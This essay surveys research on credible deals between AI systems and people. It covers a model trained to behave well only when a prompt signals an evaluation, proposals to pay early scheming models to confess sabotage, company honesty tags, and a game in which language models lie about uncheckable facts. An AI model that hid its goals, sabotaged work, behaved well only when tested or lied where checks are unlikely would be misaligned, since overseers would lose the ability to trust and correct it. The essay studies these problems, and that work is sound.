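Researchers could also train some opportunistic agents on purpose and count how many pass each test. This would give them the probability that an opportunist produces a clean record, which they need to apply Bayes' rule. Santos-Grueiro took a step toward this by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. The model complied perfectly under the open signals, and ordinary training methods were enough to produce it, so a model that behaves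 well only in tests is at least possible. A test that caught most such models would provide much stronger evidence about an agent of unknown type, though agents that became opportunistic by accident might hide it differently.

Anything researchers learn in this way applies to the agent as it was when they examined it. The agent may change afterwards, as Parfit pointed out about people who make promises. Developers can rule out one kind of change by leaving the model unchanged after testing. But new instructions, tools or memories can also change how an agent behaves, so an operator who adds them has to test it again.

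## How could people and AI systems make promises that the other side believes?

An AI system has reasons to distrust people. Developers often test models in invented situations without telling them, and they control what a model reads during training and afterwards. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares this testing to the boy who cried wolf, because a model has little reason to take a real offer seriously if any offer could be a test.

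The developer is now the sender and the model is the receiver. Suppose developers offer a model payment for admitting that it has sabotaged their work, but only 1 in 100 such offers is genuine. A model that can't tell which offers are genuine should give each one a 1% chance of being real. If the model loses 1 unit of value by admitting sabotage, whether or not the offer is real, the payment must be worth at least 100 units to it. If half of the offers were genuine, a payment worth 2 units would be enough. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* calls this markup "trust inflation", and it can make a deal too expensive even when both sides would gain if the model believed the offer.

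### Why anyone would bargain with an AI system

Some people are interested in offering deals to AI systems because they worry that training will produce systems whose goals conflict with their developers' goals. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) consider a system that hides its goals but has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control. It expects its developers to replace it with a more capable one that may not share its goals. Stastny and his colleagues propose paying the early system to reveal its deceptions, report security flaws and do honest safety research.

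Suppose that, without a deal, people can expect to control 79% of the future's resources, the early system 1% and a more dangerous later system 20%. If the early system's help would cut the later system's share to 10%, people could promise the early system 5% and keep 85%, which would leave both people and the early system better off.

This plan may not work. *A taxonomy of barriers* notes that if AI progresses quickly, there may be little time between systems that developers can control without paying them and systems too powerful to buy off. Payment can also create the wrong incentives. Transformer suggests that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme to sell the evidence. The legal scholar Peter Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave the system worse off, because its developers might then alter it or decide not to use it.

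It is also unclear what a model wants, or whether payment matters to it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to its tasks. In some cases they also offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. When they offered a deal, it accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to raise its objections with Fish. The experiment is some evidence that offers can change what a model does, but not that it will work for pay.

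### Three ways to be honest with a model

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the analyst Lukas Finnveden proposes that AI companies decide in advance when they will be honest with their models. He wants such a policy to meet three main criteria. Models that understand it should be able to trust people when trust matters most. Models should also be able to work out what the policy is and when it applies, which favors simple rules. Developers must remain free to use falsehoods when these greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He also considers whether a policy is morally acceptable, since AI systems may have interests that matter.

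These criteria allow many kinds of deception. Developers can give models false information about weapons, mislead them about security measures or stage fake opportunities to seize power. Finnveden thinks developers could tell models that some of what they have read on these subjects is false, without saying which parts, and keep most of the benefit of the deception. Experiments that test how models behave in strange situations are a harder case, because a genuine offer would also be strange.

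Finnveden would stop researchers from faking deals with AI models. A company would list the situations in which it might need a model's trust, such as paying the model to reveal its goals or asking whether the model consents to its work. Researchers would not lie in those situations or stage close imitations of them. Finnveden admits he has no precise test for what counts as too close.

He objects to a past experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide harmful behavior, because researchers made something like an offer and did not follow through when the model confessed. He approves of Greenblatt keeping the main promises to Claude 3 Opus, although the prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In future, he would tell the model that other statements might be wrong but that the company would keep these specific promises.

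The company could reserve a phrase, which Finnveden calls an "honesty string", and always be honest with a model when the phrase was present. It would also never deceive the model about what the phrase was, and would remove the phrase from anything users typed. This would restrict experiments less, because researchers could still lie when the phrase was absent. A secret cryptographic key might not be safer, because Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

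He would also have companies compensate models. If people later found out that a model had taken an action it reasonably believed would help them at its own expense, they would share enough of the benefit with it that it had no reason to regret helping. A model that believed this could treat a fake offer as real, because it would expect compensation either way. Companies would save the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and ideally its prompts, so that people could later work out what they owed.

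Offering a model compensation replaces one promise it must believe with another, that it will be compensated. If helping means giving up 3 units of value and the compensation is worth 5, the model must be at least 60% sure of receiving it to break even. If a model values a payoff next year half as much as the same payoff now, compensation that arrives after ten years must be 1,024 times as large as immediate compensation to be worth as much. Finnveden accepts that compensation far in the future has no value to a system that cares only about the next year.

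### A draft policy with honesty tags

Finnveden then worked with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton of the research group Forethought on a sample policy for an AI company. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (May 2026) would have the company reserve a pair of tags and promise not to lie to a model, or otherwise intentionally deceive it, in any statement between the tags. The promise rules out misleading truths, like Mary's answer about Valentino, but not honest mistakes.

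The draft allows two exceptions. A model's initial training text may contain false statements between the tags, since that text may include public discussions of the tags. The company may also test a model on tagged falsehoods if the model has to withstand every possible input and the company can't filter out the tags. Before doing so, the company must train that model not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

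Only designated administrators could use the tags, and they would use them rarely, so a model shouldn't take the absence of tags as a sign of deception. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages and train models to recognize imitations. It would log every authorized use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. Employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation.

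Researchers could still lie outside the tags. The company would therefore make sure that the models it released understood the policy and remembered it when someone offered them a deal. Some experiments require a model that doesn't know the policy, such as one that believes it is human. Researchers could still run these, but they generally could not make false offers of cooperation to the model.

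The draft includes only a statement of intent on compensation, along with a commitment to save model weights and the prompts from experiments that deceive models. Forethought has not worked out how a company could change the policy, or which commitments should be hardest to change. It is also unsure what limits to place on methods that change a model's beliefs without giving it anything to read, such as altering its internal activity.

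Anthropic has expressed a similar aim but hasn't adopted such detailed rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, the company says it hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts". It is still considering how to balance being honest with Claude against the need to test it in artificial scenarios.

### When is a marker worth believing?

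A marker such as a tag is useful only if people almost never attach it to a falsehood. Suppose again that 10 offers in 1,000 are genuine, and all 10 carry the tag. If one in a hundred of the fake offers also carries it, a tagged offer has only about a 50% chance of being genuine. If only one in a thousand of the fake offers does, the chance rises to 91%.

Staging fewer fake offers also helps. If researchers staged 90 instead of 990, a tagged offer would have about a 92% chance of being genuine even if one fake in a hundred carried the tags. Finnveden's rule against faking deals would therefore make his reserved phrase more believable.

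If models can't tell companies apart, one company can make a marker unreliable for all of them. Suppose ten companies each make 10 genuine marked offers, and one of them also marks 100 fake ones. Half of all marked offers are then fake, so even an honest company's model would expect half of the marked offers it sees to be fake. Separate markers would let models judge each company by its own record. Under Forethought's draft, companies would also filter out one another's markers, so that outsiders can't easily use a more trusted company's marker.

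The model must also be able to learn how a company has used its marker, but the company controls most of the evidence. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, notes that a company could invent a signed contract or a foundation's website, and that an honesty string could be part of a test. Forethought hopes that early public commitments will produce a large body of discussion that is hard to fake. The company would include this discussion and internal records of how it used the tags in training data where possible, and would promise not to remove evidence of violations.

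### Why would a company keep its word?

*Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* challenges this whole approach by arguing that for every honest offer, there is a fake one that looks the same to the model and costs the company less. A self-interested company will choose the fake, so a model that understands this will believe neither offer. The adviser has the same problem when there is only one exchange.

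One reply is that faking a deal convincingly may take more effort than making an honest one. A commenter cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the word "the" in an instruction was enough to make a test scenario look suspicious. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a method that can already give a model plausible false beliefs by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. The method seems to work at least as well on larger models. So a model that notices an oddly worded email might still believe a false history of its developer's promises.

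A company that breaks a promise may also lose the trust of later models. Suppose future deals are worth 1 to the company in each round and its discount factor is 0.95. If later models are certain to learn of a broken promise and would then refuse all deals, the company will keep any promise that it would gain less than 19 by breaking. If the chance that they find out is only one in ten, the limit falls to 1.9. Public reports and protection for whistleblowers raise that chance. An outside auditor would probably raise it more than a compliance officer who works for the company. Forethought also suggests that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations.

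A company's record of keeping small promises has the same weakness as an AI agent's record on small tasks. A company that paid the $4,000 it owed might still cheat if it owed billions, especially if it expected to make few deals afterwards.

Even a sincere company may be unable to keep its promises. New managers could reverse its decision, or a government could object to the deal. An AI system generally can't own property or enforce a contract in court, so people could take back its payment. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the system's interests. The system would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* instead has the company sign a contract with a person the system trusts, who could enforce it under existing law.

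A simpler solution is to compensate the AI system at once with something it can verify and nobody can take back, such as computing time that it uses immediately. This removes the need for a long-term promise, but such compensation has little value to a system that cares mainly about the distant future.

Negotiating can be risky for an AI system because showing interest in an offer may reveal that the system has something to confess. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests telling every system to negotiate as if its goals conflicted with those of its developers, even if they don't. With this deliberate babbling, developers would learn nothing from the negotiation unless the system accepted the offer.

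### When an AI system makes the promise

People also need to know whether an AI system will keep its side of a deal. Developers can buy evidence of past sabotage relatively easily, because they can often check it before they pay. A promise not to sabotage future work is harder to verify, so Stastny and colleagues suggest holding back most of the payment until people have better tools for examining a model's internal workings and can judge whether it complied.

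The larger the payment, the less reliable those tools need to be. Suppose a system will receive 10 if a later inspection clears it, and sabotage would gain it 6. If inspections always clear honest systems, they must catch more than 60% of saboteurs to make honesty the better choice. If they wrongly fail one honest system in ten, they must catch more than 70%. These figures assume that the system expects people to pay and values later payments as much as immediate ones.

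Information about a deal also has to reach every copy of the system that could break it. One copy might accept an offer in a conversation that the others have no information about, and the same model might behave differently in another role. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the deal, or adding a summary to later prompts, but they are unsure how reliably this would work.

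Some claims about ability are easier to verify. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to reward AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. They assume that agents can hide abilities but can't fake ones they lack, so a client needs to make success worth more to an agent than hiding what it can do.

Agents may also need to make promises to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which agents trade too quickly for people to oversee directly. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, powerful systems that can't make enforceable commitments may waste resources on monitoring and preparing for conflict, and miss trades that would benefit them all. A third party could help by recording which promises each agent keeps, if agents couldn't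 escape their records by changing their names.

Software also allows a commitment that people can't make. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If one owner changes their program to exploit the other program, the two no longer match, so the other program defects and the owner gains nothing from the change. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*.

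Programs that read each other's code can make believable promises only if each can confirm that the code it reads is the code that will run. This approach is harder to apply to language models because nobody can read a model's billions of weights as a simple rule. Even if two agents confirmed that they run on identical models, they could behave differently because their owners gave them different instructions.

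### Messages that mix checkable and uncheckable claims

Most real messages contain some claims the receiver can check and some she can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how language models handle this in a game called MIXTALK. The sender might represent a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and each one it mentions slightly reduces its payoff. The receiver can make a limited number of checks, each of which reduces its own payoff, before estimating all the facts. The receiver benefits when its estimates are accurate, while the sender benefits when the receiver estimates some facts accurately and overestimates others.

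The sender incurs a penalty if a check exposes a false claim. The less often the receiver checks, the larger the penalty must be to deter lying. If she checks half of the claims at random, the penalty must at least equal the sender's gain from an undetected lie. If she checks one claim in ten, it must be at least nine times that gain.

Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table gives the results for the version with 12 facts. The scores for false claims and omissions weight facts by how much they matter to the sender, and a score of 0 means there were none.

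| Model | False checkable claims | False uncheckable claims | Omissions | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
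| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Grok, GPT-5-mini and Kimi distorted uncheckable facts more than checkable ones, as one would expect when only checkable lies are penalized. GPT-4.1-mini made no measurable false claims but left out many facts. It scored only 0.06 less than Kimi, the most successful sender, on a scale from −1 to 1. The games were independent, so GPT-4.1-mini could not have built a reputation for honesty. The models also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much lying helped.

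The models were almost equally accurate as receivers, but GPT-4.1-mini spent so much on checks that it ended with a loss. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Five models are too few to establish this, and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles.

The researchers then changed what the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When GPT-5-mini couldn't check claims and making them cost Grok nothing, Grok made far more false claims, and GPT-5-mini became more suspicious and less accurate. When GPT-5-mini could see the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying but left out unfavorable facts. Unraveling, in which the receiver assumes that any omitted fact is unfavorable, would have made those omissions useless, but silence is harder to interpret when mentioning a fact has a cost.

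Receivers can learn to make better choices about which claims to check. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. In the version with 24 facts, Grok then spent about 19% less on checks, and its payoff as a receiver rose by 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.
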